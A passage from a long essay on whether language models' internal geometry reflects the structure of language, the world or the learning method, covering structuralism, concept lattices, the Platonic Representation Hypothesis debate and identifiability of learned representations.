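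The procedure also works for units smaller than words. The endings "-er" and "-est" both fit after "big" and "larg", and vowels mostly fit between consonants. Grammar and meaning don't need separate treatment. "House" is related to "houses" and "farmhouse" in the same vector space, but in different directions.

To explain how form can reveal meaning, Gastaldi returns to Saussure's claim that nature doesn't supply the units of language ready-made. Suppose someone who knows no English can't hear the difference between "plead" and "bleed". She may learn to hear it by noticing that one goes with courtrooms and the other with blood. Distinctions in experience help her divide up sounds, and distinctions in sound, such as that between "river" and "stream", can help her divide up experience. Saussure compared language to a sheet of paper, whose front we can't cut without also cutting the back. If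 sound and meaning have divided each other up in this way, a program that processes only text can recover distinctions of meaning, because the cuts on one side record the cuts on the other. Gastaldi calls this the structuralist hypothesis and offers it to explain what language must be like for word embeddings to succeed.

The hypothesis would explain their success, but the success is weak evidence for it, because factorisation also works on things that aren't signs. Ecologists apply it to tables of plant species and sites and recover hidden gradients such as moisture, often bent into a horseshoe like the one for historical years. They don't conclude from this that a species is defined by its differences from other species.

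Gastaldi's best reply is that ecologists start with species that botanists have already identified, whereas in language the same analysis is also supposed to find the units. But he admits that word2vec doesn't do this, since it starts from words that are already separated. Current models use tokens chosen largely by how often strings of characters recur. This is closer to what he wants, but it doesn't test whether replacing one string with another changes anything else. He also says that perception's role in meaning is still far from clear.

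### From a table to formal concepts

Bradley and colleagues attribute word2vec's surprising results to "the algebraic structure underlying linguistic data" rather than anything magical about neural networks, because word2vec implicitly factorises a table of word associations. They add that one can get comparable results directly from the table. They are right about the network, but the analogy tests by Karkada and colleagues showed that how the counts are treated still matters a great deal.

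Vectors impose the arithmetic of numbers on words. To see what else the table contains, Bradley and colleagues reduce it to yes-or-no answers about whether a word fits a context. Suppose a very small corpus gives this table:

| | the _ slept | the _ barked | they _ fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | no | no |
| dog | yes | yes | no |
| run | no | no | yes |

A formal concept is a set of words A paired with a set of contexts B. B must contain exactly the contexts that every word in A fits, and A must contain exactly the words that fit every context in B. To find one, we can start with any word, list its contexts, and then list all the words that fit them. "Cat" fits only "the _ slept", and "dog" fits that too, so the result is the pair of "cat" and "dog" with "the _ slept". "Cat" doesn't form a concept by itself because no context singles it out. The table has five formal concepts:

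| Words | Contexts |
|---|---|
| cat, dog, run | none |
| cat, dog | the _ slept |
| dog | the _ slept, the _ barked |
| run | they _ fast |
| none | all three |

One concept is below another if the other contains all its words. The lower concept has all the contexts of the higher one, and usually more. The concept with no words is at the bottom. {dog} and {run} are directly above it, {cat, dog} is above {dog}, and the concept with all three words is at the top. {run} is neither above nor below {dog} or {cat, dog}.

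We can also combine concepts. The meet of two concepts contains the words they share, and the join contains every word that fits all the contexts they share. {dog} and {run} share no context, so their join contains all three words, including "cat", which is in neither. An order in which every collection of elements has a meet and a join is called a complete lattice.

This algebra doesn't obey all the laws of "and" and "or". In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". But here, taking the join of {dog} and {run} and then its meet with {cat, dog} gives {cat, dog}, while taking the two meets first and then joining them gives only {dog}.

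Bradley and colleagues observe that each concept is also a small rule for combining words with contexts, because any of its words can go with any of its contexts. They connect this with compositionality, the building of expressions from parts. However, every combination such a rule allows is already marked "yes" in the table, so the concepts summarise the corpus but do not by themselves predict any new sentences.

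### Forty characters and a thousand words

Bradley and colleagues first tried the method on the 40 most common characters in English Wikipedia, excluding punctuation. Most were letters and digits. A character's context was the characters immediately before and after it, which gave 1,600 contexts. For example, "h" stood between "t" and "e" in about 38% of its occurrences and between "p" and "o" in about 0.4%.

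In the factorised table, the strongest pattern separated digits from letters, the second separated vowels from everything else, and the third picked out special characters. The formal concepts made finer, overlapping distinctions. "A" appeared in concepts with "e", "i" and "o", with "o" and "u", and with "y" alone. "3" appeared with other digits, such as "2", "4" and "5".

They repeated the analysis for the 1,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, using the words immediately to the left and right as contexts. One of the ten strongest patterns had "europe", "scotland", "england" and "france" at one end and "want", "needs", "army" and "could" at the other. Some groupings were less tidy, such as "show", "boy", "project" and "move".

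In the lattice, "france" shared one concept with "britain", another with "england" and "london", and a third with "europe" and "scotland". "Could" belonged with "might", "must", "should", "would" and "'ll", but also with "did", "ca" and "wo". "Ca" and "wo" are what remain of "can't" and "won't" when the corpus separates "n't". The concept that "could" shares with "did", "ca" and "wo" is therefore a class of words that take "n't". A grammarian would recognise this class, but the program was given no information about grammar.

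### Keeping the probabilities

To get yes-or-no answers, Bradley and colleagues had to choose a cutoff and count any probability above it as a "yes". With a cutoff of 1%, a word that fits a context 0.9% of the time counts as not fitting it at all, while 1.1% and 38% count as the same. They suggest using enriched category theory to avoid this.

In mathematics, a category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. Enriched category theory replaces the set of arrows from one object to another with something else, such as a yes-or-no value or a number. With yes-or-no values, applying this theory to a table gives exactly the table's formal concepts. With numbers, it gives graded concepts, to which words and contexts can belong to different degrees.

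Suppose "the _ slept" accounts for 3% of the occurrences of "cat" and 2% of those of "dog", while "the _ barked" accounts for 0.01% and 4%. In the graded version, the pair's fit with a context is the lower of the two words' values, which is 0.02 for "slept" and 0.0001 for "barked". A cat that barks in a children's story therefore counts only slightly, and nobody has to choose a cutoff for whether a word fits a context. Bradley and colleagues describe the result as a way to combine the lattices for all possible cutoffs into a single object. They present this as a direction for research, and the lattices in their paper still depend on cutoffs.

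Factorisation can be extended to long sequences, but they know of no equivalent for concepts. Their contexts reach one unit to each side, while a language model uses everything that came before.

### Which lattice, and compared with what?

Every yes-or-no table produces a complete lattice, whatever it is about, even if we fill it in by tossing coins. Of the 512 ways to fill in the nine cells of the cat-and-dog table, 36 (about 7%) give exactly the same arrangement of five concepts. A lattice with many concepts isn't a sign of structure either, since a table with 40 rows and 1,600 columns, filled in by coin tosses, would have more than a hundred million concepts on average. As with Newman's objection to Russell, we learn something only by finding a particular structure in a specified relation.

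Bradley and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem. They write that replacing an object with a free construction on it "can't immediately reveal much about the underlying object". For example, giving each word in a dictionary its own axis lets us add "salami" to "therefore", but only because numbers can be added. Similarly, the meets and joins come from the yes-or-no values, so any information about language must come from the table.

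The structuralist can reply that the lattice's structure does come from the text, and a comparison with shuffled text supports this. If we shuffled all the characters of Wikipedia, "h" would stand between "t" and "e" about 1% of the time, and so would every other character. All the rows of the table would be the same apart from chance variation, and the lattice would shrink to two concepts. The actual text gives a lattice with recognisable groups of vowels and digits. Bradley and colleagues report no such comparison, but it seems unlikely that the vowels were grouped together by chance.

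The cutoff is a more serious weakness. In the cat-and-dog example, raising it from 1% to 2.5% removes the "yes" for "dog" in "the _ slept". There are still five concepts, but {cat} replaces {cat, dog}, and nothing connects the two animals any longer. Bradley and colleagues mention 0.001 as a possible cutoff for characters, but they use about 0.03 in the lattices they print and 0.01 for words. They also show only concepts with many contexts. These choices are reasonable for an illustration, but anyone making a claim about the structure of English would have to show which concepts remain when the choices change.

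It would also be a claim about a corpus. Bradley and colleagues complain that current neural models don't reveal the structural features they rely on, but they build their own lattices from corpus counts and don't show that any language model contains one.

### Weatherby's *Language Machines*

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, extends the argument from word vectors to chatbots in his book *Language Machines* (2025), which draws on Gastaldi's work. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says that the whole system of signs determines meaning and produces reference to things as one of its functions. He accuses both sceptics and enthusiasts of "remainder humanism", the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. In his view, the models have captured language but not intelligence, which he isn't sure is a coherent idea.

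Weatherby's main evidence is that nobody can reliably distinguish the models' writing from people's, but this has the same weakness as other arguments from success. A better argument is that a trained model represents a single state of the language, fixed until its developers update it, and Saussure held that the present relations between words tell us more about their values than their history does. Weatherby concedes that no model has the total distribution of a language, only a much larger part of it than anyone could study before. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) goes further, arguing that because the models train on so much of the internet, what they represent approximates language itself.

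Saussure would probably have objected. He separated language from speaking, by which he meant what people actually say, and a corpus is a record of speaking. He also thought that both halves of the sign were psychological, and a text contains neither concepts nor sound-images. There may also be no single structure for a model to approximate. According to *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), each kind of model constructs its own picture of the sign system that a data set implies. For example, Bradley and colleagues derived both vectors and lattices from the same table.

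Defining words by their relations also raises an old worry about holism, the view that each word's meaning depends on all the others. If it does, any change might alter every meaning. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) examines whether distributional models face this objection, and notes that many chatbot models depart from the core distributional approach. The problem appears in our table if we add the context "the _ purred", which only "cat" fits. This creates a sixth concept, {cat}, and changes the relation between "cat" and "dog", even though we have added no context for "dog". Structuralists can accept this, since "mutton" affects the meaning of "sheep" in the same way, but they still have to explain why most small changes seem to leave most meanings unchanged.

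The philosopher Pete Wolfendale is more sympathetic. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book, he recalls thinking that word2vec was the clearest vindication of Saussure yet. But he holds that meaning depends mainly on inferences between whole sentences, and that an account that starts from single signs neglects them. To understand "west", one must know that if Los Angeles is west of New York, then New York is east of Los Angeles. A parrot that says "That's red!" whenever it sees something red doesn't know that red things aren't green, so it doesn't understand the word.

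The lattice of cats and dogs illustrates his point. Its order shows which sets of contexts include which, and this is different from entailment. "Dog" should fit most contexts that "animal" fits, but the order does not in general mean "is a kind of". In our table "dog" fits every context that "cat" fits and one more, so on that reading a dog would be a kind of cat.

Wolfendale thinks that language models learn implications and mere associations without separating them, and that this is why they have been better at style than at logical consistency. He speculates that reasoning models, which are rewarded for correct answers, may be starting to separate the two. If he is right, part of what makes words meaningful comes from training that adds judgments of right and wrong to the patterns in text.

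## Convergence between models: is the shared structure in language, the world or the method?

The patterns in a table of word counts have at least five possible sources, whether we turn them into vectors or into a lattice. The circle of months is a good test case because the months form a cycle in the calendar, independently of English.

| Possible source | How it could produce the circle | What would test it |
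|---|---|---|
| The language | English has its own names for the months and its own phrases about them | Corpora in unrelated languages |
| The world | Snow and long days return every year | Models trained on images |
| Speakers' minds and culture | People divide the year into twelve and celebrate on fixed dates | Corpora from societies with another calendar |
| The learning method | Factorising a table tends to produce waves | Other networks, or artificial data |
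| The measurement | Researchers choose the words and the directions to plot | The same measurement on mismatched data |

Several of these contribute to the circle. The method supplies the waves, which also appear when ecologists factorise tables of plants. The yearly return of snow and heat comes from the world, but the division of the year into twelve months is a convention. Some circles are purely cultural, such as the one formed by the days of the week, since nothing in the sky repeats every seven days.

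Texts from other climates and calendars could separate the influence of the world from that of culture. In an Australian corpus, "beach" should go with January, so we would expect the months to keep their order while the seasonal words move half a turn around the circle. The months of the Islamic calendar begin about 11 days earlier each solar year, so Ramadan passes through all the seasons in about 33 years. In texts that cover several decades, seasonal words like "skiing" and "beach" would not help order these months. If the months still formed a circle, it would have to come from fasts, festivals and the habit of listing months in sequence.

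English seems to contribute little to the circle apart from the misplaced "May", which is also a verb.

Researchers have mostly compared models with each other instead. If models that differ in some respect still have the same structure, that difference is unlikely to be the source of the structure.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind, that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even in different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, texts and images are shadows of one world, and larger models recover more of that world from them.

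The vectors of a language model and an image model have different lengths and different axes, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. An image model turns the pictures into vectors, and a language model does the same with the captions. For each picture and its caption, one lists the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions, and counts how many items appear on both lists:

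score = (1/n) Σ_i |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

Here N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the two lists for item i, and n is the number of items. The score is 1 if all the lists match and about 0.01 (10/1,023) if the models have nothing in common.

Language models that predicted text better also matched image models more closely, and the relation was roughly linear. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

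Their mathematical argument relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity that word2vec implicitly factorises. They assume a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description. The pictures of any two events then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. PMI is therefore the same in both media, and so is the geometry of any model whose dot products reproduce it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem, which also assumes that the different media represent the same world.

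The assumption that each description has one matching picture is very strong. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

Their study of colour is the closest parallel to the months. They compared how language models arrange colours with an arrangement based on which colours occur together in small photographs. Both roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. English can't be the only source of this structure, since the photographs contain hardly any words. But the result doesn't show whether the structure comes from the world or from the human mind, because people choose what to photograph, and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes.

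### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Text models agree with each other much more closely than with image models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program, vec2vec, that translates one text model's embeddings into another's. It was trained on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it never had the same passage in both forms. One part of the program translates vectors, and another learns to distinguish the translations from genuine vectors. The translator is trained to make them harder to distinguish, under three further constraints. First, a vector converted into the program's internal form and back, without translation, should come out nearly unchanged. Second, a vector translated into the other model's space and back should end up near its starting point.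 Third, translation should preserve how similar passages are to each other. When Jha and colleagues dropped either of the last two constraints in a test on one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero.

In the main test, the program had to find a passage's vector in the other model among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different underlying networks, it was right between 82% and 100% of the time, while comparing the vectors without translation almost never worked. Jha and colleagues report the best of several training runs because the training is unstable.

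This can work only if the cloud of points has a distinctive shape. If the twelve months formed a perfectly regular circle, the program could not match them, since the circle looks the same after a turn of one month. It could identify January only from irregularities in the circle or from other words, such as "snow". The result also differs greatly from the trivial matches that worried Newman, because each passage has one correct counterpart and the program finds it from the shape alone.

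It can also fail. On medical records, accuracy for the same pairs of models ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the two models was CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, accuracy on ordinary text ranged from 0% to 72%.

Jha and colleagues claim a universal structure only for models that share a medium and a training objective. Such models are trained on much the same kinds of text, so their agreement could come from the language, the world, the writers or the common method.

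Artificial languages can help separate the effect of the method from that of the language. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) trained three types of network on pairs of invented languages. The two languages in a pair had the same word frequencies and were equally predictable, but differed in which words tend to follow which. Picozzi then compared the networks' predictions after various beginnings. Switching the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended difference between these predictions, while switching the type of network changed almost nothing.

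So the design of the network is unlikely to be the source of this structure. Some agreement is expected, because any two networks that predict a language accurately must make similar predictions. Their internal vectors can differ more. On natural text, the average agreement among ten models was 0.88 for the geometry of their predictions and 0.62 for the geometry of their middle layers.

### How much agreement is chance?

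In 2026 the main dispute became how to measure similarity between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide and deep models can score as similar even when they have nothing in common.

Width mainly affects global measures, which use the similarities between all the items and not only the nearest ones. A popular measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one makes a table of the similarities between every two items and centres it at zero. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional, and one might expect about 0 for unrelated models. But if we match the items at random, a classical formula gives the expected value as

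√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which each model's vectors vary appreciably. With 100 and 400 effective dimensions and 1,024 items, this is 200/1,023, or about 0.20. Vectors that vary in more directions push it higher. The chance level for shared neighbours is 0.01 however wide the models are.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

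Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They reassign the captions at random, so that a photograph of a bridge might go with a caption about a beetle, and then repeat the whole search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

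corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of language and image models on the Wikipedia pictures. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

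Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction can remove a global trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. Their corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model now seems to agree less. Shi and colleagues found that the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. After correction, the correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 models but barely changed for another family, Pythia. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested.

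They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their reply weakens the evidence against it but adds little for it. The LLaMA-1 trend rests on only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues were also surprised to find that the trend reversed when they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, so the search for the best layers can't be the whole explanation.

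Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on how researchers measure it. Shi and colleagues trimmed extreme values and scaled all vectors to the same length, as Huh and colleagues had done, and found that shared neighbours and CKA both rose with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models. Without the trimming, both fell as model size increased.

### Neighbours, distances and detail

Unlike CKA, the shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two properties with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. For each model, they joined all 1,024 items into a single network with the smallest possible total length of links. They counted the links that appeared in both models' networks. After the shuffling correction, this overlap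 still generally rose with the models' ability.

Both kinds of agreement shrank when You and colleagues required the distances to match as well. In one version, a shared link lost about three fifths of its weight if its length differed by 10% between the two models. The average score then dropped to 39% of its previous level for neighbours and 35% for the connecting network. You and colleagues conclude that models share relations much more than distances, at both local and global scales.

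Shi and colleagues doubt that the network is as global as it looks. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

The number of items also affects the measured agreement. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be nearest only because the set contains nothing more similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. An image model's nearest match can then be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The score for neighbours shared between text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the score for two models of the same medium stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between text and images held steady only when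 the list of neighbours grew with the collection to include the nearest 1%.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that relies on echoes. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the collection's larger size, which puts the ten nearest items closer together. Their explanation is compatible with the agreement being coarse.

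Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Poor captions may be part of the reason, since those on Wikipedia are short and often describe little of the picture. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a clearer trend with careful descriptions of photographs, even after cutting them to a tenth of their length. Language models that scored higher on general knowledge and science agreed more with an image model, but mathematics scores had no significant relation to agreement. With good captions, agreement between the best text and image models reached a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium.

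### Why images point to the world

If an image model trained without captions arranges pictures roughly as a language model arranges their captions, the obvious explanation is that the pictures and captions are about the same things. English grammar can't be the reason, because the image model has never encountered it. Agreement between a text model and an image model is therefore better evidence of structure in the world than of structure in language. When two text models agree, the shared structure could come from either source.

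Picozzi compared language models with an image model trained without language and found a rank correlation of 0.39 between their geometries. 84% of that association remained after controlling for how often words occur together in text, so those counts don't explain most of it.

Some agreement extends to how models use their vectors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps these directions from a text-only Llama model to a model that also processes images. They then subtracted the Llama direction for "dog" from the one for "elephant", neither of which they had used in the fitting. They rotated the result and added it to the second model's vectors for a photograph of a dog. The second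 model then identified the animal as an elephant. Similar rotations worked for image classifiers trained without text.

People still influence this evidence. The classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that researchers took from a database of English nouns, so language entered through the choice of categories. People also photograph what interests them. According to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), the agreement between image and language models reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgements. We would expect this whether the agreement came from the world or from the human mind. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may favour designs that produce humanlike results. Pictures from satellites or unattended cameras would make a cleaner test.

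The structure that text models share with each other but not with image models would include plurals and verb agreement, but also concepts such as freedom of speech and the days of the week. An image model can learn from snow and bare trees that winter differs from summer, but it would struggle to tell Tuesday from Wednesday. So the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 doesn't measure how much grammar the text models have learned.

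### The disjunction problem

Even perfect agreement between models would leave a philosophical difficulty, which Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take from Jerry Fodor. Fodor was criticising the idea that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Dogs may usually cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light can cause it too. The disjunction problem is that, if causes fix what the state represents, it represents "dog or horse", and someone who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. Causation alone also doesn't determine whether the state represents the animal, the light it reflects or the image on the retina, since all three are among its causes.

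Two models may both respond to the same mixture, so comparing them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two image models classify every husky photographed in snow as a wolf. They may group the pictures identically, but we couldn't infer from this whether they represent wolves or a category that includes both wolves and huskies in snow. The circle of months is ambiguous in the same way. A point on it might represent March, the weather typical of March, or the words that tend to appear near "March". These vary together, so any number of models could agree on the circle, whichever of the three it represents.

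Landau and Keren distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The weaker reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. The stronger is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues encourage the stronger reading when they relate their hypothesis to the view that science is converging on the truth. The objection is aimed at this stronger reading. The weaker one is enough for many claims about structure, since the months can form a cycle in a model's vectors whether or not anyone knows what the vector for "March" is about.

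Landau and Keren also treat the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem, but this seems to be a mistake. Shuffling the pairs detects similarity that arises by chance, but Fodor's problem remains even when the similarity is perfect and none of it is due to chance.

Some philosophers answer Fodor by arguing that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so a dog state set off by a horse is in error. Ruth Millikan derives such functions from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, on which learning and feedback can also give a state its function. To apply it, researchers would have to find out how the rest of a network uses the state. Murphy and Brostow's experiment begins to do this by testing how changes to a model's internal vectors change its answers. But a direction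 that makes a model output "elephant" might have the function of indicating elephants or only of predicting the word, and these functions are hard to distinguish in a network trained on text.

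## Underdetermination: what predictions and probes leave open

Even if two image models agree on every photograph, their shared category could be "wolf" or "wolf, or husky in snow". This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well. With language models, the problem arises even before we ask what a vector is about. A complete record of a model's predictions doesn't determine which vectors produced them, and researchers who can inspect the vectors can still disagree about which algorithm the network carries out.

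### Same predictions, different angles

A language model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of two vectors, f(x) · g(y). The vector f(x) represents the context x and comes from the last layer of the network, while g(y) represents the token y. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a context has the vector (2, 1). The scores are 2 and 3, and the cosine of the angle between the token vectors is 0.71. If we stretch the second axis of the token vectors tenfold, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the cosine drops to 0.10, so tokens that looked fairly similar now look almost unrelated. But if we also shrink the second axis of the context vectors tenfold, the context becomes (2, 0.1) and the scores are still 2 and 3. The scores for every other context also stay the same, so no prediction changes.

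Stretching an axis is only one such change. We can multiply all the context vectors by any invertible matrix A, as long as we multiply all the token vectors by the transpose of its inverse:

(A f) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀ g) = f · g

A model's predictions therefore don't determine the angles and distances between tokens, or which tokens are a given token's nearest neighbours. Suppose a third token is at (3, 0). Before the stretch, it is 2 away from (1, 0), while (1, 1) is only 1 away. After the stretch, the third token is nearer, because it is still 2 away and the token that was at (1, 1) is now 10 away.

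Multiplying all the vectors by the same matrix preserves parallelograms. If the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman", the two steps are still equal afterwards, although a rectangle may become slanted. A circle of months becomes an ellipse with the months in the same order.

This freedom comes from having separate vectors for contexts and tokens. The circle of seasons didn't have it, because a single set of vectors had to reproduce a table of associations, and the dot products of those vectors with each other determine all their lengths and angles.

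Anyone with the file can read the numbers inside a particular network, but it is unclear which features of those numbers reflect the language. If a change of coordinates destroys a feature without changing the predictions, the predictions alone can't determine that feature. The feature may still arise regularly from the way networks learn.

### What exact agreement guarantees

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models have vectors of the same length and assign exactly the same probabilities, then a single invertible matrix turns every context vector of the first model into the corresponding vector of the second. A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, up to a stated class of harmless changes, which here are the invertible matrices.

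The proof is short. When we divide the probability of one token in context x, p(y | x), by that of another, p(z | x), the softmax total cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(y | x) / p(z | x) ] = (g(y) − g(z)) · f(x)

The left side is the same for both models. If the vectors have M entries, we can write down M such equations and solve them for f(x), which gives the matrix. This requires M pairs of tokens whose differences point in independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far shorter vectors. We also learn from the proof that the last vector for a context amounts to a list of the log-odds between possible next tokens, written in some coordinate system.

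Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the theorem to models whose vectors differ in length or fail the diversity condition. They wanted to know which linear patterns must appear in every model that makes the same predictions. One of their results translates parallel steps into probabilities. Leaving aside any parts of the vectors that affect no score, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when

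log [ p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x) ] = β log [ p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x) ]

in every context x, with the same number β each time. A parallelogram is the case where β is 1.

This condition is hard to meet. After "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", a good model must make "queen" far more likely than "king", but nothing in that context makes "woman" more likely than "man" to the same degree. The parallelogram can therefore hold only approximately in any language model that predicts English well. To the extent that it holds, it is a pattern in the odds of words and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

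The theorem applies only to the parts of the vectors that affect some score. If all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane and the context vectors have three dimensions, the third coordinate of a context vector can take any value. Large distortions in such unused directions would obscure parallel steps in researchers' plots, because those plots show the directions in which the vectors vary most. Yet researchers keep finding parallel steps, so Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the predictions keeps the distortions small. It might be the training procedure, or the developers may have chosen a number of dimensions that leaves no directions unused.

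### Almost the same predictions

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so it matters what happens when they nearly agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is usually used to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities p and q, and is zero when p and q are equal. Training on text in effect reduces the divergence between the model and the source of the text.

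In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero without their vectors being similar. Suppose one model's token vectors are arranged around a circle, with each context vector close to the vector of the token that should follow it. A second model has the same tokens in a different order around the circle, and each group of contexts has moved with its token. If the token vectors in both models are very long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same token in every context, so the divergence is close to zero. Yet for some rearrangements, no matrix turns one model's vectors into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues also found that trained image classifiers sometimes performed about equally well with substantially different vectors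 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

KL divergence allows this because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. The token's score relative to the likely tokens differs between the two models by log 1,000, or about 6.9. This is a large gap, but it adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence.

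A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares the scores themselves. For each context, one shifts each model's scores so that they average zero, squares the difference between the two models' scores for each token and adds up the squares. The average over contexts is the squared logit distance, d². The paper proves that if d² is small enough compared with the variation in the scores, the two models' context vectors must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, and then only through the bound

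d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 then guarantees at best that d² is below about 234,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

The difference shows up when developers train a small "student" network to copy a larger "teacher" network. In one experiment with images, a student trained to match the teacher's scores preserved concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. The probe's accuracy was extremely low on a student trained with KL divergence.

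This weakens one step of the argument from success. Much of grammar concerns sentences that hardly anyone writes, and a model's average performance on ordinary text is weak evidence of how it ranks them. Two models could predict the web almost equally well but organise the rare cases differently. The theorem does not show that such differences are common. Nielsen and colleagues found earlier that wider networks trained on artificial data tended to have more similar vectors, and vec2vec's translations between real text models would hardly be possible unless the models' geometries were close. But the theorem does imply that such agreement needs some explanation beyond good prediction, such as similar training.

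One way around the problem is to compare only quantities that stay the same when a model's internal coordinates change. Picozzi measures the distance between two contexts by their next-token probabilities p and q, using the Fisher–Rao distance, 2 arccos Σ √(p q). When he changed the models' internal coordinates at random without altering any prediction, agreement between their internal vectors declined steadily, but agreement in this measure did not change. Because the measure compares contexts only by what is likely to follow them, it captures purely distributional regularity and does not show how a network arrives at its predictions.

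### Random tags and dead salmon

Researchers who want to know how a network works usually begin with a probe. If a probe can predict from a word's internal vector whether the word is a noun or a verb, the network may have computed the word's grammatical role, or the probe may have memorized a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to pair the vector for "walk" with the label "verb", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

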